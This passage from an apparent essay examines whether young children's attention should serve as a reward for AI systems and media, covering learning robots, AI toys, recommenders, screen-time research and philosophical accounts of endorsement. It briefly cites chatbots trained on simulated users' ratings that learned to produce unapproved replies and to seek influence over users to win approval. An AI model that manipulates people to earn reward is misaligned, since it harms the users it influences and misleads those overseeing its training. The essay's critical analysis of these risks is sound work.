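|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame Street distractor | Producers | Which screen children watched | Attention, then learning in separate studies |
| Distractatron | Moonbug's staff | Glances at a second screen | Attention; experts later rated some content |
| Gordon and colleagues' robot | SARSA | Facial valence and expressiveness | Valence in both groups; words without a group comparison |
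| Park and colleagues' robot | Q-learning | Half engagement, half learning | Words in three groups |
| Ahmad and colleagues' robot | A trial-and-error algorithm | Gaze, smiles, speech and gestures; word recall in the test | Attention and words, with no control group |

### AI toys

All three learning robots chose from options that adults had prepared, whether seven reactions, 81 published books or three tones of voice. A toy that runs on a language model composes its own replies, so training it to prolong conversations could produce replies that no adult had written or approved, as happened when Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings.

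Companies already sell such toys. The toys need a microphone to hold a conversation, so the presence of one is not evidence of training on attention. Stronger evidence would be a privacy policy, a technical report or a former employee's account showing that the company records a measure such as conversation length and uses it to change the model. Without such evidence, the claim that a particular toy trains on children's attention is a suspicion.

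A company could tune a talking toy on children's attention without using a camera or retraining the model. The simplest attention signal is how long the child keeps talking to the toy. The company could give half its toys one personality and half another, see which personality led to longer conversations, and use that one in every toy. The children's attention would then have shaped the product, even if the company could truthfully say that it never trained a model on their data.

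### AI-generated videos for toddlers

*How the attention economy impacts young children*, an open letter published by the American early-childhood charity Zero to Three, describes AI-generated nursery rhymes with obvious mistakes, such as a song whose words do not match the number of forks in the picture. It argues that in the worst cases nobody with any knowledge of child development was involved, and that the aim is to hold a child's attention until the advertisement. Its account of why people make these videos is opinion, and the letter is not evidence that anyone trained a video generator on children's viewing.

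A publisher can tune generated videos without training a model. It can upload a hundred, see which ones attract the most views, generate more like those, and repeat. Human producers work this way too, though each attempt costs them much more. In 2017, CoComelon's creator, Jay Jeon, rebuilt the series around a toddler called JJ and switched to 3-D animation, and according to Time its monthly YouTube views nearly doubled in two months.

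Researchers have begun to identify visual features associated with popularity. *Capturing Children's Attention* (2025) analysed 38,598 videos from leading children's channels on YouTube and found that bright, strongly coloured thumbnails with text were associated with higher engagement, derived from viewership data. *Exploring the Visual Frontier*, from the Indian School of Business, describes a study of whether optical flow, a measure of apparent movement between frames, drives popularity. In October 2026, the newspaper Punjabi Jagran reported on a study of visual motion and screen time. Its headline was that animated videos attract children's attention but do not improve their ability to learn.

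Viewing figures cannot show whether a toddler or a parent picked the video, and successful channels may simply be able to afford better artwork. A developer could still use a model that predicts views from such features as a reward for a video generator, much as Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used predicted gaze, without recording any children.

The same measurements can help people avoid such videos. Common Sense Media's *Attention Capture* scores children's videos for "flicker", meaning how quickly and sharply the picture changes from frame to frame, to estimate how stimulating they are. One score will miss some of what matters. Christensen (2025) notes that researchers don't agree on a definition of a fast-paced video. Some count cuts per minute, while others count changes of scene or character, or measure the intensity of sights and sounds. A generator trained to keep flicker low might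 learn to hold attention with sound instead.

### Recommendation

Shepherd and Kidd name YouTube Kids among the platforms whose recommendation algorithms favour whatever is predicted to hold attention longest. They rely on general works about the attention economy, and a technical account from the company would be stronger evidence. Kuaishou has published such an account, but its app is for a general audience. According to a 2023 industry report that Shepherd and Kidd also cite, about half the buyers of digital video advertising measure attention with biometric methods such as eye tracking. This does not show that any children's service trains on gaze.

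Moonbug has joined a YouTube initiative to promote "high-quality, age-appropriate content", according to Tubefilter's *Moonbug’s UCLA partnership will bring more “child development research”* (2026). The initiative can change what toddlers see only if YouTube measures quality separately from viewing, for instance by having child development experts rate the videos.

The best-supported case of children's attention serving as reward may involve general-audience video apps rather than children's products. Many toddlers watch videos on a parent's phone, through the parent's account. If the app's recommender trains on viewing time, it will treat the toddler's viewing as the adult's. Under Kuaishou's published scheme, a clip that a two-year-old watched for unusually long would count as +1, just as it would if the parent had watched it that long. This could happen without the company intending it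 or knowing about it. It would also be hard to detect from outside, because the records would show only nursery rhymes played on an adult's account.

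## What attention-holding media do to young children

In most studies of children's programmes, researchers either show children a few minutes of video and test them straight afterwards, or follow families for months or years and compare children who had more screen time with those who had less. The experiments can establish cause and effect, but only over minutes. The longer studies cover the period parents worry about, but it is hard to separate the effects of screens from those of everything else in a child's life.

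### The first minutes after a cartoon

Much of the experimental work began with Lillard and Peterson (2011), *The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television*. They randomly assigned 60 four-year-olds to spend nine minutes watching the cartoon SpongeBob SquarePants, watching the educational cartoon Caillou, or drawing. SpongeBob changed scene completely every 11 seconds on average, and Caillou every 34 seconds. The children then did four tests of executive function, the skills people use to pursue a goal, such as holding things in mind and resisting impulses.

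| Test | SpongeBob | Caillou | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved a puzzle with two discs and three pegs | 15% | 35% | 70% |
| Score for touching toes when told "head", and the reverse | 19.7 | 33.2 | 30.6 |
| Seconds waited for a bigger snack (maximum 330) | 146 | 257 | 242 |
| Score for repeating numbers backwards (maximum 15) | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The SpongeBob group waited about 0.8 standard deviations less than the Caillou group for the bigger snack, a large difference. On a combined score for the other three tests, the SpongeBob group did clearly worse than the drawing group (p = 0.004), but its difference from the Caillou group was borderline (p = 0.05). The groups hardly differed at repeating numbers backwards. Nobody tested the children beforehand, and each group had only 20, so part of the gap may have existed already. However, parents had rated the three groups' attention as about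 equal, and the results were the same for the half of the children whose experimenter did not know what they had watched.

Lillard and Peterson concluded that fast-paced cartoons could impair young children's executive function, at least temporarily. They acknowledged that they could not tell which feature of SpongeBob was responsible, since the show was both fast and full of impossible events. In *Further Examination of the Immediate Impact of Television on Children's Executive Function*, Lillard, Drell and colleagues (2015) found similar effects in 160 children aged four and six after two fast and fantastical shows. In another 60 four-year-olds, a fast and fantastical educational show impaired executive function as much as an entertainment one.

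When Lillard's team varied speed and fantasy separately, only fantasy lowered children's scores. But Essex, Bedford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toddlers Viewing Fantastical Cartoons* that the shows that lowered scores also flickered more and had busier pictures, so visual salience could have been the cause.

To separate the two, Essex and colleagues used eight pairs of clips from old Looney Tunes cartoons. The clips in each pair came from the same episode, but only one showed an impossible event, such as Daffy Duck multiplying to perform a dance routine. Thirty-six toddlers aged 18 months, the same age as the child with the tablet, watched seven minutes of the fantastical clips on one visit and seven minutes of the others about a week before or after.

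Toddlers cannot follow an instruction to ignore something, so the test used a reward. A black circle flashed on one side of a screen. A second later, a red circle appeared on the other side, and it turned into a cartoon animal when the child looked at it. A child who learned the pattern would ignore the flash and look early towards where the animal would appear. The children did 15 rounds before watching and 15 after each of three blocks of clips.

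By the last block, the share of rounds with a correct early look had risen by 45 percentage points with the ordinary clips and by 28 with the fantastical ones (p = 0.04). Essex and colleagues estimated the effect at about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small, and only about 25 children provided enough data in that block. The difference across all blocks was not significant (p = 0.09).

The toddlers' fixations lasted about half a second on average with both sets of clips, and the fantastical clips did not make them quicker to look at the flash. Essex and colleagues conclude that trying to make sense of impossible events tired the children's voluntary control of attention, and they found no sign that involuntary attention had become stronger. They acknowledge that the children may instead have been slower to learn where the animal would appear. The clips were also imperfectly matched, since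 the fantastical ones had 19 cuts rather than 14 and about 23% more flicker. Statistical tests favoured no real difference in flicker, but eight pairs is a small sample.

This weakens the 2011 result as evidence against fast editing, because impossible events alone could explain it. *Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children's cognitive resources* (Dolan, 2025) describes a later meta-analysis by Ashley Hinten and colleagues that is consistent with this. They pooled 19 studies of pace with 1,431 children and found no significant overall effect. In 16 studies of fantasy with 1,297 children, those who watched fantastical programmes did moderately worse straight afterwards.

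The studies of fantasy disagreed widely, and in some of them fantasy improved performance. Hinten expects the effect of fantasy to be short-lived, for example that a child might find it hard to follow instructions just after watching. Pace may also have narrower effects, since Hinten and colleagues found that it affected attention and impulse control more than skills such as planning. *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention* (Namazi and Sadeghi, 2024) reviewed 15 papers with conflicting results and also found an effect of pace on attention.

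The most relevant result for a system that learns from gaze may be that fixation length did not distinguish the two sets of cartoons. Software that monitored only fixation length could not have detected that one set left toddlers doing worse on the test.

### Screen use over months and years

Children who use screens more tend to have somewhat more difficulty with attention. *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children* reviewed 16 studies of executive function at ages two to five and found that more exposure was commonly associated with worse results, although the strength of the link depended on study design. *Early childhood screen time as a predictor of emotional and behavioral problems* followed 2,492 Chinese children, nearly half of whom had some screen time at six months. Screen time at that age predicted hyperactivity at four.

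By contrast, the meta-analysis *Exposure to interactive media, but at low levels* found no significant overall link between media exposure and executive function across 30 studies of 7,740 children up to the age of six. Low levels of exposure to interactive media were associated with better scores. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. The Digital Wellness Lab notes that many studies rely on simple tests or on parents' reports of their children's attention. A parent worn out by a restless child may report both worse attention and more hours of television.

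Families who use screens a lot also differ from other families in income, parenting and much else, any of which could affect attention. Smith, Bedford and colleagues, in *Paying attention*, tried to reduce this confounding by comparing 12-month-olds who used touchscreens for more than ten minutes a day with those who used them less, matching the groups on age, sex, family background, temperament and measured ability. The heavier users were quicker to spot an odd-one-out, which relies on involuntary attention, and looked more at distractors. At three and a half they also had poorer working memory and switched less easily between rules, but these differences disappeared once the researchers took television into account. Early touchscreen use did not predict later attention control.

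Smith and colleagues describe a theory that would explain lasting harm. Screen media direct every viewer's eyes to the same place, so a toddler who watches a lot gets less practice at deciding where to look. Smith and colleagues' results do not support the theory's claim about long-term effects, although the results might differ in a group with much heavier average use.

Restlessness can also lead to more screen time, because parents give more screens to children who are hard to settle. Suppose that calm toddlers get 30 minutes a day and restless ones get 90 because their parents need the break. A survey would find that screen time is associated with restlessness even if the screens had no effect. Petrova (2026), in *Calming kids with screens creates a developmental feedback loop for most families*, reports on a study of parents who use devices to soothe upset preschoolers. Screen use and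 self-control influenced each other over time in most of the children, though in a small subset screen use appeared to drive the change. Following children over time helps to establish what came first. *Reciprocal Associations between Electronic Media Use and Behavioral Difficulties in Preschoolers* did this and found that mobile phone use at the start was associated with more hyperactivity and inattention later. The problem remains even in such studies, since a child may have been restless before the study began.

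The figures in this literature can sound larger than they are. *Digital media exposure and pediatric health* cites a Canadian study of 18-month-olds in which each extra 30 minutes a day on mobile devices was associated with more than double the odds of a parent-reported speech delay. If 5% of children had such a delay, doubling the odds would raise the figure to about 9.5%. If screens were the cause, that increase would still matter a great deal across a whole country. But the association may also arise because parents more often hand a phone to a child who says little.

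Randomly assigning families to change their screen use avoids confounding and reverse causation. Smith and colleagues began such a trial in 2022 with 105 families, and asked some to remove screens in the hour before bed for seven weeks. Most families managed it easily. The researchers were still analysing the effects on sleep and attention when they described the trial. Even with those results, seven weeks without bedtime screens would be weak evidence about the effects of years of daytime viewing.

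### Lost conversation and shared viewing

Even a good programme takes time from other activities. When a toddler points at a ball and says "ba", a parent can say "Yes, ball", roll the ball over and wait for the next attempt. The child has to start this exchange and an adult has to be free to answer, but a screen that holds the child's attention keeps the child from starting it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the lost exchange is part of W, the value of what the person would otherwise have been doing.

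*Digital media exposure and pediatric health* describes the developmental risks as greatest when screens replace good interaction with a caregiver or when no adult is involved. If that is right, part of the harm depends more on the household than on the clip, and the same half hour of viewing harms a child more when a parent was free to play than when the child would otherwise have been lying awake in a cot. Sarah Kucker and Julie Schneider report in *Early media exposure* (Barr, Munzer and Nielsen, 2025), a collection of research papers, that social interactions offset the harmful effects of digital media on children's vocabulary.

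Watching together may preserve some of the exchange between parent and child. *Is all screen time bad for children?* (Carl, 2026) describes a review of 30 studies in which the effects could depend on the content, the child's age and whether a parent watched too. *Screen Use, Child Development and Family Involvement in Children Aged 2–7 Years* cites a study that found strong emotional swings and negativity in 39% of children who watched without a parent and 25% of those who watched with one. In another study it cites, children whose parents were present less than half the time had 11 times the odds of poor impulse control. The uncertainty range for that estimate is from under 3 times to 46 times, so the direction of the link is much clearer than its size.

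These comparisons have the same weakness as the studies of screen time, because parents who watch with a child probably also talk and read to the child more at other times. The earlier study of books that Park and colleagues cite gives better evidence that an adult's help matters. Children learned more words from a story when the reader explained them.

When a television character asks a question and pauses, the programme continues in the same way whatever the child answers, even if the child has left the room. Television cannot give contingent replies, which depend on what the child has just done, but an AI companion could. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* (2026) warns against treating the two as interchangeable, and notes that children who spend more time with screens may get less practice at reading faces and tones of voice. Even a tablet that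 replies well could displace interaction with a parent who would have replied better.

### The dispute over CoComelon

Parents most often meet this argument in connection with CoComelon, the cartoon whose makers tested episodes against a second screen. In July 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics answered a question about the programme from the parent of a two-year-old. It said child development experts had criticised CoComelon for its fast pace, shallow educational content and features that capture and hold a child's attention. It also said no research had tested whether the programme helps or harms toddlers' development. It advised parents to sing along, ask questions about what is happening, and follow an episode with related play, such as bringing out blocks after an episode about blocks.

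The UCLA centre that works with Moonbug, CoComelon's owner, took a more favourable view, based on a similar lack of evidence. Moonbug had asked it to find out whether research showed that videos could be addictive for preschoolers. The centre's director, Yalda Uhls, said in *‘CoComelon’ turns to UCLA to prove its videos aren’t addictive* that it found no such evidence in the published research. She also said that preschoolers learn less from programmes with frequent cuts, but that the cuts do not harm their attention span. That fits the meta-analysis of pace fairly well. She recalled several episodes that showed unsafe behaviour, though she did not describe them.

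Moonbug commissioned this work and benefits from the conclusion, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. The Academy confirms the main point, since it also knew of no studies of CoComelon's effects. This lack of research doesn't show whether the programme is harmful or harmless. The Center for Scholars & Storytellers' *Building Learning Principles for Preschool Video* (2026) explains how the centre wants Moonbug to use its advice. Learning consultants would join at the start of a show and review at least three versions of the scripts and edits. The centre calls this a standard it is working towards, which not every show meets yet. The plan is meant to make programmes better and doesn't assess how existing ones have affected the children who watched them.

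### Media that adapt to one child

None of these studies tested an AI system trained on a child's own attention signals. In the experiments, every child in a group watched the same few minutes of video. The longer studies mostly counted hours without recording how the content was chosen.

The argument about lost conversation carries over most directly, because it depends mainly on how long the child watches and little on who or what picked the clip. If training on gaze lengthens sessions, the child loses more time with other people, unless an adult joins in or the tablet replaces time the child would have spent alone.

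The findings on fantasy apply to software trained on children's attention only if the training favours impossible events. It might, since research cited by Essex and colleagues suggests that children may linger on an event they cannot explain. But the same training could favour a slow story about a digger if that is what a particular child looks at longest. Personalisation can also help when the reward includes something of value to the child, as the reward for Park and colleagues' storytelling robot did.

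Researchers could test this by giving families identical tablets with the same library of clips. Half the tablets would select clips based on the child's gaze and half would select them at random. After some months, the researchers would measure the children's attention control, their vocabulary and how much they and their parents talked. If every tablet had the same daily time limit, any difference between the groups would come from how the clips were selected. Without a limit, the difference would also include the effect of longer sessions.

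## Whether endorsement matters, and who could give it for a child

Even if a trial found that gaze-selected clips neither helped nor harmed the children who watched them, some people would object that the children never agreed to this use of their attention. Others would reply that toddlers never agree to most of what adults arrange for them. The dispute depends on why a person's reflective approval should count for more than their behaviour, and on whether anyone can give that approval for someone who has never been able to reflect.

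### Frankfurt on wanting to have a desire

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will. Teaching notes from Pomona College explain his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to be one's will. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand patients, but does not want to act on it, and so has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

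Frankfurt also compares two drug addicts. One wants not to act on the craving, takes the drug anyway, and can say that the force behind the act is not their own. The other takes the drug without considering which desire they should act on. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton", and he applies the term to all non-human animals, young children and some adults.

A camera might record the same behaviour from Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts. For Frankfurt, reflection matters because it determines whether people want to be moved by the desires that move them. An 18-month-old watching clips on a tablet has no view about whether to be moved by the desire to watch, so the tablet cannot override the child's considered judgement. But for the same reason, the child's long looks lack the authority of an adult's considered choice.

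The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes other accounts, which base that authority on judgements about what is worth doing, on long-term plans, or on what a person cares about. Caring might begin earlier than reflection, since a two-year-old can stay attached to a blanket for months without having any opinion about the attachment. Others require people to recognise reasons, or to assess and change their own motives, which an 18-month-old could not do when choosing between clips.

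Reflection can also go wrong. The Pomona notes ask whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants, and why reflection should stop at the second order. Someone raised to be ashamed of a harmless wish may want to be rid of it, but might live better by acting on it.

### Sugden's defence of unreflective choice

The British economist Robert Sugden rejects the idea that people's preferences deserve respect only after reflection has corrected them. He starts from evidence that people's choices depend on how and when they face them. Many behavioural economists respond by trying to work out what a person would choose with full information, attention and self-control. Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* objects that this assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Nobody has described the reasoning by which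 this agent would reach consistent preferences. Sugden suspects that no such reasoning exists, and that people's thoughts about what matters in life shift with context as much as their shopping choices do.

In one of Sugden's examples, an investor called Norma puts one value on an investment when she hears its final payout and another when she hears its rate of return, although the two descriptions are equivalent. Researchers who find that she misunderstands compound interest treat the first valuation as the correct one. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. Someone who shares his view could say the same about the news readers in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment. Asking them for their "ideal" article put them in a different context, and it is not obvious why the answer should outrank what they wanted to read.

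Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* proposes judging economic arrangements by opportunity, meaning people's ability to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on when they face a choice. They need not know those preferences in advance. A 30-year-old can sensibly want a larger pension without knowing whether, at 70, they will spend it on a cruise or leave it to a home for stray dogs. Sugden's "responsible agent" accepts future preferences as their own, even ones they would not choose to have now.

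Sugden was replying to Christian Schubert, who argued in a 2015 article of the same title that this agent lacks psychological substance and makes a poor role model, because people often want to restrict their own future choices. Sugden accepts that some people want outside limits, for example on addictive products, but thinks such cases are exceptional. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's criterion an improvement that still makes too little use of psychology. For adults, an app that exploits impulses may be one of the exceptions Sugden allows.

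His argument is much weaker for the toddler. Sugden addresses citizens who are thinking about what markets do for them, and his criterion protects their opportunity to get what they want and are willing to pay for. The child with the tablet has made no purchase and often no choice. When a jingle draws the child's eyes to the screen, the child has not compared that clip with another. The software selected the clip and the parent selected the tablet, so the parent is the consumer whose choice the criterion protects. A tablet that showed four pictures and waited for the child to touch one would give the child a little of the kind of opportunity Sugden values.

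Sugden's criticism of the inner rational agent still applies to adults who claim to know what a toddler would "really" prefer. A rational chooser inside an 18-month-old is even less plausible than one inside Norma. A parent who limits tablet time can better defend the limit by saying it is good for the child than by saying the child, deep down, wants it.

### When children begin to judge their own states

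Endorsing a desire takes several abilities, including noticing what one wants, recognising that one could want something else, and knowing when one may be wrong. Children acquire these abilities at different ages.

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested whether toddlers understand that other people's desires can differ from their own. Each child tasted crackers and raw broccoli, and nearly all preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both and, for half the children, showed delight at the broccoli and disgust at the crackers. She held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked for some. Of the 18-month-olds who gave her anything in this condition, 69% gave her broccoli. Nearly all of the 14-month-olds who responded gave her crackers, though few responded.

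The average for the 18-month-olds combines two very different results. Half of those younger than about 18.3 months chose wrongly, as they would by guessing, but only 8% of the older ones did. The two groups had only 26 children in total, but a child of the tablet user's age could fall into either. The test also concerns another person's desire for food, so a child can pass it without having any view about whether their own desire for crackers is a good one.

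Children of about this age can also act on their own uncertainty. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, hid a toy under one of two boxes, sometimes behind a curtain so that the child could not see which. After a delay, 80 infants aged 20 months had to point to the box they wanted. The researchers had taught half of them to ask a parent for help instead if they wished. Those infants pointed correctly 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. They gave about as many right answers as the other group but fewer wrong ones, and those who asked for help both with and without the curtain asked more often with it. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* reports that even younger infants register how likely their decisions are to be right.

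Fourteen of the 40 infants who had learned to ask for help never did so. They may have felt confident, or may not have understood that they could ask. Untrained infants sometimes turned to their parents too, but no more often when the task was hard. An ability to signal doubt may therefore stay hidden until an adult offers a way to use it. The infants in this experiment were unsure where a toy was, whereas a child watching half an hour of clips has no comparable right answer to be unsure about.

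Children learn to put uncertainty into words later. In one standard task, a child sees three toys, an experimenter hides one, and children as old as six often insist that they know which it is. Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, changed the task so that a partner needed the child's advice to win a sticker. Three-year-olds who had only a blurred view of the hidden toy then said that they did not know in 81% of trials, compared with 2% when they could see it clearly. When the experimenter who had hidden the toy asked instead, children with the blurred view said so in 45% of trials. Control experiments gave mixed evidence on whether the partner's need for help caused the improvement, but the results show that a child's apparent self-knowledge can depend a great deal on who asks and why.

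In *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021) asked parents of children under four which abilities their children had, and estimated the ages by which a quarter, half and three quarters of children would have each one.

| What parents say the child is aware of | 25% of children (months) | 50% (months) | 75% (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own desires | 6–7 | 8–9 | 12–13 |
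| Their own mistakes | 10–11 | 12–13 | 16–17 |
| Their own emotions | 12–13 | 18–19 | 24–25 |
| That other people may want different things | 22–23 | 28–29 | 32–33 |
| That things may not be as they appear | 18–19 | 28–29 | 40–41 |

The earliest ages parents gave depend on questions with lenient criteria. The example for awareness of one's own desires was preferring chocolate to broccoli, and an infant can have that preference without being aware of it. Parents also put the age at which children understand other people's desires almost a year higher than Repacholi and Gopnik found in their experiment, possibly because a careful test can reveal abilities that parents don't notice in family life.

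Children take years longer to understand that somebody is trying to influence them. In *Desires and beliefs*, Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025) gave 59 children aged five to eight tasks that required working out what one person thinks another wants or believes. The children scored below chance when the tasks involved a desire to avoid something or a false belief. A child who has trouble with this will probably also struggle to see that a company wants them to want something.

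Research on advertising tests the point more directly. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 38 articles on people aged 6 to 17. In one Australian study of a McDonald's advertisement, only 40% of children aged 11 and 12 understood that it was meant to change their attitudes, although more understood that it was meant to sell something. Across the review, understanding advertising better did not protect young people from its effect on their attitudes. Similarly, *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy* found that clear labels helped 15- to 18-year-olds recognise advertising without changing their attitudes or what they intended to buy. In *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, however, children's understanding of a video's selling intent did play a part in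 how they responded to it.

A nine-year-old who says "I wish I could stop playing this" may therefore be like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who does not want his desire but has too little power over it. A developer who waited for that child to stop playing would miss a judgement the child had already made. There is no single age at which children become able to endorse or reject such a system, and none of these experiments tested whether children want to want what a screen shows them.

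### Parental consent

A parent can agree to the tablet on the child's behalf, and often has good grounds for deciding, because parents see the child at bedtime as well as in front of the screen and live with the results. Data-protection law gives parental consent a formal role, but that does not settle whether it is a good substitute for the child's own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* treats the relation between children's rights and any rights adults may have over them as a separate question.

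An adult who agrees to a risk for themselves usually gets the benefit too. With the tablet, the parent gets some quiet while the child bears the risk. This conflict doesn't make the parent selfish, since a break matters for its own sake and may make them kinder for the rest of the evening. But almost any tablet that plays clips would provide some quiet. Training on gaze makes the quiet last longer because the child finds it harder to look away. The parent therefore has the most to gain from the feature that most needs scrutiny.

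The parent may also know too little to agree to it. A parent can't tell from the words "adapts to your child" on a box whether the software uses gaze as information or as reward. Even an accurate description at the time of purchase would cover only the clips the software chose then, and a few months later the software may have learned things about the child that nobody knew at purchase. Parental consent is more convincing when parents can see what the system has learned to do and can easily refuse, for instance because a version without gaze training is also on sale.

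### The child's best interests

Judging the tablet by the child's best interests doesn't require anyone's endorsement. The test is how the clips affect sleep, language, play and time with other people. This standard also gives an outsider grounds to disagree with a parent, which consent alone does not.

Somebody must decide what counts as good for the child and how much each good matters. If the tablet teaches a child ten words and displaces an hour of rough play with a brother, we cannot determine by measurement alone whether the exchange was worthwhile. Sugden's objection to observers deciding what matters in other people's lives has some force here, although a toddler cannot make the decision in their place. Ordinary families would fail a standard that required the very best for the child, since few parents choose every toy and meal that way. It is easier to defend a minimum standard,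 under which the tablet must not leave the child worse off than they would have been without it.

### Feinberg's open future

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a right to an open future. Some rights belong to adults because only adults can exercise them, but other people can violate them while the future adult is still a child. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that Feinberg calls these rights-in-trust and compares the person who guards them to a trustee. Cutting off a small child's legs, for example, would violate the right to walk that the child would have had later. The trustee protects the future adult partly against the child's own present wishes, and presumably also against parents. The aim is for the child to reach adulthood with as many opportunities as possible, and so with the best chance of self-fulfilment.

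This gives weight to the child's future judgement without predicting it, just as Sugden's pension saver does not need to know what they will want at 70. In the tablet case, the most important opportunity is probably the child's ability to direct their own attention, which they need to pursue almost anything else. If training on gaze lastingly weakened that ability, Feinberg's argument would count strongly against the training, even if the parent had agreed to it.

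No study has tested whether it does. Every upbringing also closes some possibilities. A family that spends its weekends sailing has less time for the piano, and counting the options that remain would be hopeless. Feinberg's partial answer is that upbringing should strengthen a child's natural tendencies. But toddlers naturally look toward movement and noise as well as toward things they may come to love. The tablet could strengthen their tendency to look at movement and noise while its makers described it as following the child's interests.

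### The approval of the later adult

The child may one day be able to make the kind of backward-looking judgement that *Constructive Alignment* relies on, but the tablet may have helped shape the person making that judgement.

Suppose that adults who grew up with the tablet rate a childhood with it 8 out of 10 and a childhood without it 5, while adults who grew up without it give the reverse ratings. Each group approves of its own upbringing, so later approval would justify either giving a child the tablet or withholding it. A system with enough influence over children could win their later approval for almost anything, and rewarding it for that approval would create an incentive to seek such influence, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did with their simulated users.

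Some theories of autonomy do not treat this as a defect. One view holds that people govern themselves when their motives fit their own higher-order attitudes, and on its strictest versions the origin of those attitudes is irrelevant. An adult who is glad to be easily captivated by screens would then be autonomous even if a tablet had produced both the habit and the gladness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this view with accounts that emphasise reasoning, under which someone whose education removed the ability to question their own attitudes would be governed by their "programmers". Anyone who finds it absurd to call the screen-captivated adult autonomous has a reason to ask how an approval came about.

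Parents also shape the adults who later thank them, so a rule that discarded every influenced judgement would leave none. Approval still counts for more if the person maintains it after a full explanation of what the software was rewarding, has known other ways of living, and could have come to disapprove. When the influence encouraged approval, regret is stronger evidence than approval, because the person came to regret it despite that influence. Both judgements come some twenty years too late to change the tablet the person used as a child, but they could inform what companies sell to later children.

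### Three possible conclusions

Few writers have addressed this exact case, so the arguments for each conclusion come mostly from neighbouring debates.

One conclusion is that a young child's involuntary attention should never serve as a reward in training AI. The best argument for this rule is that the child cannot object and the maker cannot notice a mistake, and a company that cannot detect its errors should not build a system that gets better at producing them. The argument does not depend on the tablet bypassing the child's will, which would be hard to show if Frankfurt is right that young children have no view about which desire should move them. The rule would still allow producers to learn from attention, as the makers of Sesame Street did when they used eye movements to improve a reading segment.

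The rule's weakness is that it also prohibits harmless cases. Software that used a child's gaze to choose between two picture books that a good nursery teacher had picked would break the rule but pose little danger to anyone.

Another conclusion is that attention may be used as a reward only where a separate measure shows that the child benefits. Park and colleagues' storytelling robot is the best example. Half of its reward was for engagement, so a ban on rewarding attention would have ruled that reward out, even though the robot taught children more words than one with fixed stories did. Requiring a separate measure also answers the objection that looking proves nothing about welfare, because the evidence of benefit comes from that measure instead.

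The demand has to be specific to be useful. Even that experiment could not show whether the engagement half of the reward helped, and a vocabulary test would not detect a loss of sleep or conversation. The evidence would also cover only how the system behaved during the trial, and software that kept learning could behave differently afterwards. A company that took this conclusion seriously would compare versions with and without the engagement reward, measure several things that matter to the child, and repeat the test after the system had changed.

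On the most permissive view, the tablet is one more thing that parents may choose. They already decide on food, stories and television without proving that each is beneficial. Caregivers also respond to gaze. A father who sees his daughter's eyes light up at a silly voice will do the voice again, though she has not endorsed it. Defenders of this view can ask why, if that is acceptable, it becomes wrong when software does it.

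### A responsive parent and a trained system

For a few seconds, the father and the tablet may do exactly the same thing, but they will differ over the rest of the afternoon. When his daughter turns away, the father may keep going for a moment, but he can also see that she has had enough, and he wants her to eat, sleep and get to know her grandmother. He uses her gaze to judge how the game is going, while a tablet rewarded for each second she looks is trained only to keep her looking.

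He is also a poor optimiser. He knows perhaps a dozen voices, gets tired of them, and has dinner to make. The tablet can try thousands of clips, use what worked on other people's children, and repeat the best one indefinitely. His limits protect the child when his judgement lapses, while a flaw in the tablet's reward can affect every child who uses it. If the game leaves the child overexcited, he has to get her to sleep, and he may choose a quieter game tomorrow. The tablet's reward doesn't include anything that happens after the screen is off.

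None of this depends on the father being human. Imagine a nanny whose employer pays her only for the minutes a child spends looking at her. She may be fond of the child, but her wages give her a reason to interrupt the child's every attempt to look away. Most parents would want to change that contract before they asked whether she had done any harm. A grandparent who wakes a drowsy baby for one more smile is also, for that moment, acting rather like the tablet.

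The comparison with caregivers therefore supports systems that adapt to a child's gaze to serve some other aim, but gives little support to systems that treat gaze as the aim. It also leaves the parent's authority largely intact. A parent may reasonably leave a child with a nanny for an hour, but that decision relies on the nanny wanting something for the child, not only the child's attention.

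## Adults who cannot reflect on or report what they want

Adults with severe impairments also rely on other people, and increasingly on software, to interpret their gaze and expressions. How much anyone should trust gaze as a guide to what a person wants depends on whether that person can still reflect but barely communicate, has lost the ability to reflect, or never had it.

### Speaking with the eyes

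Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually paralyses people but often spares their eye movements. A person with ALS can type by looking at letters on the screen of a device that speaks the words aloud. But the person also needs their eyes to read the screen, so the device has to distinguish between choosing a letter and only looking at it. *iPhoneme* (2026) calls this the Midas touch problem, because the device may select anything the person looks at.

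The usual solution is a dwell-time threshold, typically 500 to 1,000 milliseconds for each letter. At five letters to a word, a one-second threshold would limit users to 12 words per minute even if their eyes jumped instantly between letters. *iPhoneme* reports typical speeds of 5–10 words per minute. Holding the gaze steady is also tiring.

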